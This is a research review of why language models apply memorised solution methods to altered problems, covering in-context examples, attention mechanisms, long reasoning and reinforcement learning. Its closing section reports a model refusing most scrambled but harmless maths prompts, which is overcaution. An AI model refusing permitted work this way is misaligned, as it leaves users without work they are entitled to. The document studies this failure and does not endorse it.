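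The three reasoning models in MATH-Perturb didn't show losses like these. With the original problem and solution as an example, o1-mini's score on the hard set stayed level and the other two models' scores rose by one or two points. The two studies used different models and different kinds of examples. Huang and colleagues used short solutions to nearly identical problems, while Wang and colleagues used long solutions to problems that might share little more than a topic. A near-copy with a changed condition may be a more useful example than a loosely related problem, since more of its solution still applies.

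Both situations can arise in practice when software searches a library of solved problems for the closest match and adds it to the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested how reliably such a search would find the original of a modified problem among all 279. They measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right item always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It was 0.986 for the hard set, so the search would nearly always return the original, whose method no longer fits.

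### Other ways an example can hurt

Examples can lower scores even when they contain no solution method. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, reports that models did notably worse at mathematical and scientific reasoning with three examples, which gave only the answers, than with none. Its likely explanation is that models imitated the format and answered at once instead of working through the problem. Most models did better with examples on question answering and summarisation, where the format matters more. A drop in reasoning scores after adding examples is therefore not evidence that models misapplied a method unless the examples showed a method.

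*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) uses examples whose method only partly fits the question. Each question combines two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, but some of the examples show only one of the two. Adding more of these single-task examples hurt performance on harder combinations, even for large models of the time such as Llama 2 70B. On many other tasks, they barely affected the large models as long as the prompt also contained plenty of examples of the full combination, which consistently helped. A model that copies half a method when the question needs both halves is making an error close to the one studied here, although these tasks involve no long reasoning.

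The closest equivalent of Luchins's experiment gave a different result. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested whether worked examples would make GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models persist with a longer method of solving mathematical problems. The examples raised scores in both conditions tested and didn't change the number of steps the models took. The paper still concludes that the models show mental sets, because they needed several steps to be accurate on problems that people can solve in one. This is weak evidence, because Luchins's effect is a change caused by practice, and the examples didn't change the length of the solutions.

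Examples can also change which problems a model fails without changing how many. *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026) describes a model attempting nine physics problems using a computer algebra program. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it solved five. With three examples chosen to represent the field broadly, the success rate was the same, but most of the failures were on different problems. Three examples tailored to the problems gave the best result, including the only correct solution to one of the nine. With so few problems, a second run with identical examples might also have failed on different ones, and the same doubt applies to o1-mini's 24 flips each way.

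## How does an example in the prompt pull a model towards its method?

Comparing scores with and without an example shows that the example can make a model's answers better or worse, but it doesn't show how. To find out, researchers have changed parts of the network while it runs. Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives every earlier token a weight and takes more information from the tokens with higher weights. A worked example can influence the solution below it only through these heads.

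### Copying what came next

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head attends to "Dursley" because its record matches the current token, "Mrs", and then raises the probability of "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that the model did not see together in training.

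Copying from earlier text can also lead to wrong predictions. The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions Mrs Dursley twice before it mentions Mrs Potter. As induction heads formed during training, the model got better at predicting repeated names in this passage but worse at predicting that first "Potter", because it now predicted "Dursley" there.

Some induction heads match text by type as well as word for word. This matters because a worked example rarely repeats the question's exact wording, so exact copying wouldn't explain much. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the right type, even when other lines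 shared a word with the current one.

To test whether these heads matter, they switched them off. In small models made only of attention layers, this removed almost all in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They had no such test for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same point in training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills this gap. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences only at chance level, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

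### Summarising the task

Two groups found another mechanism in 2023. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with ten solved examples of a simple task, such as finding a word's opposite. They then scrambled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, and restored the normal output of one attention head at a time. A few heads did much more than the rest to bring back the right answer. Adding up their average outputs for a task *t* gives its function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task:

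*v*ₜ = Σ *āₜ*, summed over the selected heads

In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, ten of the 448 heads were enough to produce the function vector. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 5.5% of the answers right on average across six tasks. Adding the vector to its internal state raised this to 57.5%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer when it had ten proper examples. The vector triggers a procedure that the later layers carry out, rather than containing the answer itself.

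Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted a similar summary, which they call a task vector, and tested what happens when it conflicts with the examples. In one test, the examples showed a model how to give the next letter of the alphabet, but the researchers inserted the vector for capitalising a letter. The model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. In another, it followed the inserted vector 95% of the time, although the examples called for a different verb form. The model relied mainly on the vector and largely ignored the examples.

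Hendel and colleagues calculated each vector using a dummy question, so it held no information about the question the model later had to answer. If a model summarised a worked solution in the same way, the summary could represent "divide the distance by the sum of the speeds" without including which way the cars in the new question are going, and the model would have to check that separately. This is conjecture, because Hendel and colleagues tested tasks with one-token answers and leave open whether the mechanism extends to arithmetic reasoning.

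### What later work revised

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. The heads that produce function vectors were mostly different from induction heads, but each kind also behaved somewhat like the other. Switching off induction heads had therefore also removed some of the function-vector mechanism.

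Yin and Steinhardt switched off induction heads but left the strongest function-vector heads on. On tasks with ten examples, models with more than a billion parameters lost no more accuracy than when random heads were switched off. Switching off function-vector heads while leaving induction heads on greatly reduced accuracy. Induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares how well a model predicts early and late tokens. Both groups called what they measured "in-context learning", but they were measuring different things. Many function-vector heads also began as induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

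*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labour in models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. These models depended more on induction heads than ordinary models did, so the balance between the two kinds of head varies with the model's design. The two kinds can also overlap. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that perform induction on abstract patterns and whose output can be regarded as a function vector.

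*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that the heads that drive the answer are largely different from those that represent a concept the same way across prompt formats. A model might therefore have a good abstract representation of a problem that doesn't determine what it writes. How the network builds the summary is still poorly understood. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, when a prompt has only one example, no others would dilute its method.

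### Recognising a task or learning one

An example can prompt a model to apply a task it learned in training, or the model can learn a new task from it. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first "task recognition" and the second "task learning". Recognition works even when the examples' answers are wrong. In their experiments, task learning improved with larger models and more examples, but recognition didn't. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to separate attention heads, and counts both induction heads and task vectors as forms of recognition.

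To misapply a method, a model only has to recognise it. The model can already work out when two cars meet, so a solved example can prompt it to use that method without teaching it anything. Detecting that the new question needs a different method is a separate task.

The distinction grew out of a dispute over whether models learn from examples at all. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. When they replaced the answers in the examples with random ones, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The range of possible answers, the kind of text and the format affected accuracy more than whether each example's answer was correct.

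Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed this. They used more examples and measured the probabilities that models gave to each answer, which revealed changes that did not show up in accuracy. Random answers in the examples nearly always made the predictions worse when the model could do the task at all. Models could also learn an entirely new task, identifying which of two of the researchers had written a private message. But when the examples contradicted habits from training, performance levelled off before the models fully adopted the new pattern.

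A model's size affects how readily it follows the examples in a prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every answer in the examples, labelling positive reviews negative and vice versa. They scored the models against the true answers, so a low score meant that the model had followed the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' scores hardly changed. Google's largest PaLM model also followed the reversed answers, but versions trained to follow instructions did so no more often than chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as answers restored the ability to follow reversed answers.

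The later paper *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models never learn the reversed answers. Part of its evidence is that no predictions matched both the true answer and the reversed one, but none could have, because the two are opposites. A more useful result is that about half of the predictions matched the reversed answers on tasks with two possible answers, which is what guessing would produce.

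These models are all old or small by the standards of late 2026. Still, the results suggest that when the example is an original problem, a stronger model's ability to follow the prompt could lead it either to apply the example's method more faithfully or to make better use of the words that rule the method out.

### When the example is almost the same problem

A model's prediction leans heavily towards the answer given in an example that closely resembles the question. *Z-ICL* (2022) calls this the copying effect. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, tested an extreme case by putting the question itself among the examples with a wrong answer. For instance, they labelled a lime "gold" in a list of fruits and their colours, then asked for the colour of a lime. In one of the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, "gold" received more attention than any other example's answer.

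When the models recognised the task, they wavered between the wrong answer and what they knew, and larger models more often chose what they knew. When they didn't recognise it, they mostly copied the answer from the similar example, and larger models copied more because they were better at spotting that example. By this account, a model that fully understands a worked example should be harder to mislead than one that only notices its resemblance to the new problem. But the wrong answer in this experiment contradicts a known fact, whereas the solution to an original problem is correct for that problem.

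Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test much closer to a modified problem. A prompt defines four endings for made-up words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It also gives combined examples, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". The answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the closest example misses the change from "one" to "many" and writes "wug-or-um".

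Six of the 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion didn't. Yang and colleagues then stopped models from attending to particular words while answering. In models that copied, blocking the closest example's ending changed the preference most. In models that answered correctly, blocking the word "many" had several times the effect of blocking that ending.

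Detecting the changed word wasn't always enough to produce the right form. When Yang and colleagues replaced the internal state at that word with one from a different question, every model switched to the matching form if the prompt already contained it. The Pythia models rarely did so if they had to construct the form themselves, even though they had detected the word. Training a small model to ignore the closest ending also didn't enable it to produce the right form. A model that detects the change in a modified problem may likewise fall back on the example's method because it has no other.

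Training also affects how much a model copies from the examples in its prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as translation, with solved examples in the prompt. When the examples were always the most similar ones available, the models became slightly more likely to copy from them regardless of relevance. Mixing similar and unrelated examples avoided this.

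### The odds with an example

One example can both help and hurt. In the invented odds used earlier, the old method M led the alternative N by 99 to 1, and the changed word cut that lead to 4.95 to 1. Suppose an example solved with M favours M by a further 5 to 1. Favouring M is generally reasonable, because people usually choose examples whose method fits the question.

But if the example also makes "towards" in one problem and "away" in the other stand out, the changed word might favour N by 200 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

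| | Odds for M | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 99/20 = 4.95 | 83% |
| Example only adds support for M | 99 × 5/20 = 24.75 | 96% |
| Example also makes the changed word more telling | 99 × 5/200 = 2.475 | 71% |

If the model chose methods in these proportions, its chance of choosing N would fall from 17% to 4% in the second case and rise to 29% in the third. The example helps whenever it strengthens the evidence from the changed word by more than it strengthens the case for M, which here is a factor of five. The strengthening of that evidence could easily differ between problems, so the example would help a single model on some and hurt it on others, which may explain some of the flips that Huang and colleagues counted.

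M is still the likelier method in all three cases, so the example would seem not to affect a model that always chose the likelier method. To make N likelier despite the example's support for M, the changed word would have to favour N about 25 times as strongly.

### From single words to long solutions

Most of this evidence comes from short, simple tasks, often with one-word answers. Zhao, Fu and colleagues didn't study chains of thought, and none of the experiments described here traces induction heads or function vectors through a long mathematical solution. It is unclear whether anyone else has done so.

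The difference in length matters because a model's own writing becomes part of the text it continues. Once it has written the first line of the old method, its solution resembles the worked example more closely, which could strengthen the pull towards copying the next line. But each new line also gives the model another chance to return to the question. Yang and colleagues' blocking technique could help measure both effects. A researcher could give a model the original two-cars problem as an example and the altered one as the question. Blocking attention to either the example's steps or the word "away" at each line of the solution would then show which of them influences the choice of method, and when.

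## Does longer reasoning correct the error or deepen it?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. In that time it can reread the question and drop a method that doesn't fit, but it can also start well and then return to the memorised method. Jang and colleagues tested this by giving ReasoningTrap, a collection of altered problems, to models with and without long reasoning.

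The collection has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics, GPT-4o-mini proposed five unusual conditions for each of 90 AIME problems and 130 level-5 problems from Math-500. o4-mini filtered the 1,100 drafts and a person checked those that remained, leaving 34 AIME problems and 50 from Math-500. One example that GPT-4o-mini was given to imitate asks for the largest integer below (√7 + √5)⁶, but with each square root first rounded down. Both roots become 2, so the answer is 4⁶ − 1 = 4,095, and the long expansion that the original problem needs is unnecessary.

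The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten famous ones. One is Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each pair of rabbits has no young in its first two months and produces a new pair every month after that. Each month's total is the sum of the previous two, which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 144 pairs in the twelfth month. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is still one pair in the twelfth month.

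A model without long reasoning correctly kept the population constant. A reasoning model identified the condition that the rabbits were infertile, but rejected its literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as only "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

### Two measures

Jang and colleagues wanted to separate this kind of overriding from simple misreading. Their main score, p-pass@1, therefore counts only the attempts in which the model understood the conditions:

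p-pass@1 = (attempts understood and correct) / (attempts understood)

If a model understands the conditions in eight of ten attempts and answers four of those eight correctly, its p-pass@1 is 50%. If it answers the other two attempts incorrectly, its raw accuracy is 40%. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the model understood the conditions, using the first 15 paragraphs of the model's reasoning.

The other measure, the contamination ratio, is the share of paragraphs that resemble the original problem's solution more than the correct one. A program turns each paragraph and both solutions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them. Suppose a model writes ten paragraphs about the infertile rabbits. The first four have a similarity of 0.70 to the correct solution and 0.55 to the original one. The other six have a similarity of 0.64 to the correct solution and 0.66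 to the original one. The contamination ratio is 6/10, or 60%, even though those six paragraphs are almost as close to the correct solution as to the original one.

Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 40%, but dropped sharply above that. When reasoning models answered wrongly, their later paragraphs were more contaminated than their earlier ones.

### Results with and without thinking

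The table gives percentages without long reasoning, then with it. Each model attempted every problem 16 times.

| Model | AIME, p-pass@1 | AIME, raw accuracy | Puzzles, p-pass@1 | Puzzles, raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 → 24.1 | 42.7 → 20.8 | 74.2 → 38.5 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1 → 33.3 | 43.4 → 29.6 | 74.3 → 38.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 → 57.0 | 50.7 → 46.7 | 80.0 → 65.9 | 73.3 → 52.8 |
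| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 → 50.5 | 52.2 → 46.1 | 70.1 → 69.4 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 45.6 → 39.7 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.0 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 59.1 → 49.2 | 45.8 → 42.5 | 40.9 → 39.1 | 30.2 → 38.4 |

The first four rows are the cleanest comparisons because they show one model with thinking off and on. The last two compare an ordinary model with a related reasoning model.

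With long reasoning, every model did worse on the AIME items, however the score is calculated. But there are only 34 of these items, the reported margins of error are mostly between five and eight points, and only the two Qwen3 models' drops clearly exceed them. On the puzzles, thinking cut the Qwen3 models' scores by nearly half but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Which of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B did better on the puzzles depends on the score. QwQ-32B was eight points ahead in raw accuracy but two points behind on p-pass@1. The judge found that QwQ-32B understood the puzzle 98% of the time, compared with 73% for Qwen2.5-32B. p-pass@1 ignores the attempts that Qwen2.5-32B misread, nearly all of which were wrong. Excluding them is reasonable for studying overriding, but QwQ-32B is the better choice for someone who wants the right answer.

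OpenAI's o4-mini did better on the altered Math-500 problems with more reasoning. It scored 39.1% at its lowest reasoning effort, 51.8% at medium and 53.5% at high. The main results also list 39.1% for o4-mini, below ChatGPT-4o's 42.9% (both p-pass@1).

### Limiting the thinking

To test length more directly, Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after a set number of tokens and added an instruction to answer immediately. The limits were 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens for AIME, and 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 for Math-500. They measured p-pass@1 at each limit.

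| Limit on thinking | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered Math-500 | Original Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.7 | 31.1 | 51.3 | 68.7 |
| Medium | 44.1 | 52.2 | 43.8 | 80.3 |
| High | 39.8 | 57.6 | 40.8 | 82.5 |
| None | 33.3 | 75.4 | 34.6 | 88.0 |

With the low limit, the model did better on the altered AIME problems than on the originals, as expected if the new conditions made them easier. With no limit, it did much worse on them. Raw accuracy shows the same pattern, so the judge can't have caused it. This is the study's strongest evidence that long reasoning can undo a correct start, although it comes from one model and only four attempts per problem.

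A short limit on reasoning is impractical as a fix because it more than halves the score on ordinary AIME problems, and a user would have to know beforehand which kind of problem the model was facing.

Stopping early doesn't always help with altered problems either. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested it on 52 of the 84 mathematics problems, leaving out near-duplicates and those with unclear answers. The test stopped a model when its internal state changed abruptly while it was more than 90% confident of its next token. The score of a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 48.1% to 33.1%, and Qwen3-4B's stayed at 56.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that high confidence at such a point often means the model has settled on a wrong approach. If so, the effect of stopping early depends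 on where the reasoning stops as well as on its length.

### Problems with the measures

The judge probably favours models that write little. It sees only the first fifteen paragraphs of a response, which may be all of a short one, and is instructed to accept the response if any part resembles a step of the correct solution. A model that writes little and goes wrong early is likely to fail this check, and p-pass@1 then leaves out its wrong answer. If a model starts well and goes wrong later in a long response, it passes the check and its error counts.

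Embedding similarity is also only a rough guide to which method a paragraph uses. A paragraph that explains why the Fibonacci numbers don't apply to infertile rabbits may still resemble the Fibonacci solution. The measure also classes every paragraph as closer to one solution or the other, even if it has little to do with either.

The answer key is a more serious problem. Jang and colleagues print six of the mathematics problems with their answers, and three of these are faulty:

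- One asks for the solutions of (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to nine letters, with *a* to *f* taking six consecutive numbers, and asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/(*ghi*). The key gives 1/36. But (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller.
- The third asks for the least value of *a* + *b* when *b* can be any number greater than 1, so no least value exists.

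Six problems are too few to estimate how many of the 84 are faulty. Runs with and without thinking use the same answer key, but its errors may not affect both equally, because a model that searches longer is more likely to find 1/84 and be marked wrong.

The puzzles have simpler answers, but the old method also works on some of them. One describes an infinite parking garage that is partly full and asks how to make room for another car. The listed answer is to use an empty space. In the famous version, the garage is full and every car moves along by one space. That also works when the garage is partly full, so a model that gives this answer has proposed unnecessary work but has not misapplied the method.

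Even an accurate contamination ratio wouldn't show that contaminated paragraphs cause wrong answers. A model that misreads the problem as the old one from the start will write paragraphs like the old solution and then give the old answer, so the initial misreading may cause both. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives an example in which the written steps seem to have little effect on the answer. Claude Opus explained in two steps which chemotherapy drug had caused a patient's tinnitus, and removing either step left its answer unchanged.

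Other evidence suggests that earlier text does matter. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a program that predicts where a model's reasoning went wrong, deletes everything from that point and lets the model continue from there. This improved results on several mathematics and science tests without changing the model's parameters. Some of the improvement may come from having a second try. A comparison with restarts from random points would test this.

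### Results that point the other way

Reasoning models such as o1 did much better than ordinary ones such as GPT-4o on Malek and colleagues' unpuzzles. They had no such advantage on RoR-Bench, where o1 and DeepSeek-R1 lost more points than the average model.

A more recent test uses neither embeddings nor a model as judge. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, altered one detail in each of 67 textbook problems about the atmosphere so that the usual method would fail. For each problem, they calculated in advance the wrong answer the usual method would give and made sure it was at least 13% away from the right one. If all of a model's answers to a problem came within 2% of the predicted wrong values, they counted the model as having applied the usual method. The models had to answer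 by writing a program, which reduces the risk of arithmetic slips.

To rule out a lack of ability, Ran and colleagues measured how often a model failed an altered problem after solving the original. The rate ranged from 3% to 36% across nine model settings. Turning on reasoning lowered the rate for every model they tested with and without it, but never to zero. In one problem, where a standard approximation no longer holds, seven of the nine settings produced exactly the predicted wrong values.

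The lowest rates probably understate how often the strongest models make this error, because GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, proposed 62 of the 67 problems, and the researchers kept a problem only if a leading model could solve it. This selection doesn't explain why reasoning also helped models from other families.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that long reasoning can reduce accuracy even on trivial questions. They asked models to count fruits, such as an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities to the question. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

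Gema and colleagues made some of these comparisons by asking for more reasoning, and others by taking five responses to each question and ranking them by length. When a question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in the shortest responses to 30% in the longest, but asking for more reasoning had no such effect. Confusion may therefore have made its responses longer, rather than the reverse. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both kinds of comparison, which is better evidence that longer reasoning can itself reduce accuracy.

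They also presented the counting questions as famous paradoxes. When they asked o3 to reason for longer or shorter, its accuracy rose as they added distractions. They attribute this to the distractions making the paradox harder to recognise, so the model was less likely to look for a difficult problem. This fits the evidence from the reworded unpuzzles that familiar wording triggers the error.

### What might reconcile them

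Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than the length of their reasoning, whereas the cleanest comparisons in ReasoningTrap change only whether thinking is on or off. Even in those comparisons, the effect depends on the model. Differences between models can also be larger than any effect of thinking reported here. Fascendini and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 91% of the edited riddles and Claude Opus 4.6 only 30%, although both solved about 98% of the real ones.

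The way the unpuzzles were selected may also have favoured reasoning models. The writers' instructions don't specify which large models to try their edits on. If the writers mostly used models without long reasoning, the unpuzzles would be especially hard for those models.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why thinking hurts on ReasoningTrap but helps on the unpuzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, and thinking helped on harder ones until both kinds of model failed completely. This could explain the ReasoningTrap results, since many of those problems are easy, but the unpuzzles are just as easy and reasoning models did better on them.

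A more promising explanation is that longer reasoning helps when an error leaves visible signs. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tests where step-by-step calculation helps, thinking models recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that depend more on recognising patterns, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher. A wrong result in the water-jar puzzle clearly misses the goal, but the wrong answer to the two-cars problem looks plausible, so a model could check its arithmetic many times without noticing the error.

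Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on altered problems. Testing it would mean sorting the problems by whether the old method's answer contradicts something in the question, then comparing the same model's results with and without thinking on each group.

Models may also be poor at deciding when to reconsider. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines models trained on the written reasoning of other models. The trained models' choice of strategy was more closely related to irrelevant words in the question than to the structure of the problem. They reconsidered too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped. They also reconsidered too much on factual questions, and this hurt their performance.

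### Does reinforcement learning narrow the choice of method?

Jang and colleagues suspect that the cause is how reasoning models are trained. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. If the usual method fits nearly every training problem, a model gains little by checking whether it fits.

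As evidence, Jang and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-7B with five models that other groups had developed from it using reinforcement learning. All five had a lower p-pass@1 than Qwen2.5-7B on the altered AIME problems, but on the altered Math-500 problems one had a higher p-pass@1 and two had higher raw accuracy. The five models differ in their training data and goals, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which part of the training causes the rigidity.

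In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tracked a model's choice of method through training. They used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and another is 5 − 9 + 4 × 7. They grouped solutions by their opening number and operation, so the first begins with "4 ×" and the second with "5 −". A computer can list every valid solution, so researchers can see which ones a model stops finding.

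Between steps 50 and 275 of training, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. But the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts per problem fell from 33.7% to 11.1%, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. Training had made the model more reliable on some problems, but it had stopped solving others that it could solve earlier.

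The model could still complete many solutions it no longer tried. For openings it rarely chose, it completed a valid solution in only 1.8% of unaided attempts. When Zhou and Li supplied just the opening number and operation, this rose to 21.2%. In a second model, trained by a different group, the rise was smaller, from 10.4% to 18.8%.

Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward methods the model tries. Suppose a model uses a method 5% of the time and makes eight attempts at a problem. There is about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that no attempt uses the method, in which case it receives no reward, while a more common method can be rewarded again. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (G. and Henderson, 2026) points out that the reward also doesn't depend on which correct solution the model gives. In its example, a colouring puzzle has six valid solutions,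 and one came to dominate during ordinary training. Training the model more on its rarer solutions increased both its accuracy and the variety of its solutions.

If the same thing happens with solution methods, a model may be able to use a method that fits a modified problem and still never start it. This remains conjecture, because these experiments counted only valid solutions. Narrowing the choice does no harm there as long as the method the model uses most still works, but in a modified problem that method fails. Researchers could test the conjecture by saving a model at several stages of reinforcement learning and giving each saved version the original and modified problems, with and without the first line of a suitable method.

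Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes what a model can do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews this dispute. One study it cites allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found that at most 1% of the problems on two mathematics tests were solved only after reinforcement learning. On that view, the training mostly makes a model more likely to use the abilities it already had, including its habits.

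A preference for formal logic may be one such habit. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". The inference is valid in classical logic because a conditional with a false first part counts as true, but most people would reject it. Reasoning models almost always accepted it. Models without long reasoning, including some built from the same base model, often came closer to everyday judgement on questions where the two standards differ. The formal answer is correct by its own standard, so accepting the inference isn't strictly a misapplied procedure. But when Ozeki and colleagues told the reasoning models to use everyday judgement, they moved only part of the way towards it.

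Some kinds of training preserve more variety. Zhou and Li found that a model trained on worked solutions kept more than twice the coverage of the one trained by reinforcement learning. OLMo 3's developers trained it first on worked solutions, then on comparisons between better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose without a loss of variety in the first calculation.

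Rewarding variety indiscriminately may achieve little. When Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MATH problems, a standard bonus for less predictable writing raised its Math-500 score only from 77.4% to 78.3%. The score reached 83.0% when they rewarded variety only in responses that their internal measure classed as reasoning.

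## Do newer and larger models still do it, in mathematics and in medicine?

Most of the scores so far come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Ran and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still make the error.

Other recent tests are easy to misread because many of them change a problem in ways that leave its usual method working. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), classes uneven results across minor variations of a problem as robustness failures, whether or not the usual method still works. It also describes weak inhibitory control, meaning that models often stick to learned patterns when the context shifts. Applying a memorised method to a problem it no longer fits is a failure of inhibitory control.

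### Scrambled problems with the same answer

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways that change the text without changing the mathematics or the answer. Three of the rewrites alter the wording by inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swapping words for their opposites, or wrapping words in meaningless labels. Three more interleave the problem with a different one, line by line, word by word or letter by letter. Another three reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word ("two cars" becomes "owt srac"). The last four write the text into a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

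Each prompt explains the rewrite in plain English, except for the double negatives, which need no explanation. The model has to undo the rewrite and then solve the problem. A person with pen and paper could undo it, though slowly.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Some open models lost about half, including a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (47%) and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B (53%). The open models did fairly well on the word substitutions but badly on reversed text and grids. Scattering the letters breaks up the familiar tokens, which often span several letters. The Qwen3 model scored 0% on the letter-by-letter mixture. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and got none of them right.

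Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which Golikov and colleagues, after reviewing its responses, attribute to refusals rather than to a failure of reasoning. The model declined to work on most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. This explanation is plausible, since the prompt tells the model to decode a hidden message and then act on it, but they didn't test it. Their chart also shades refusals and failed answers alike, so it doesn't show how many were refusals. A simple check would be to reword the instructions so that they no longer resemble a hidden command.

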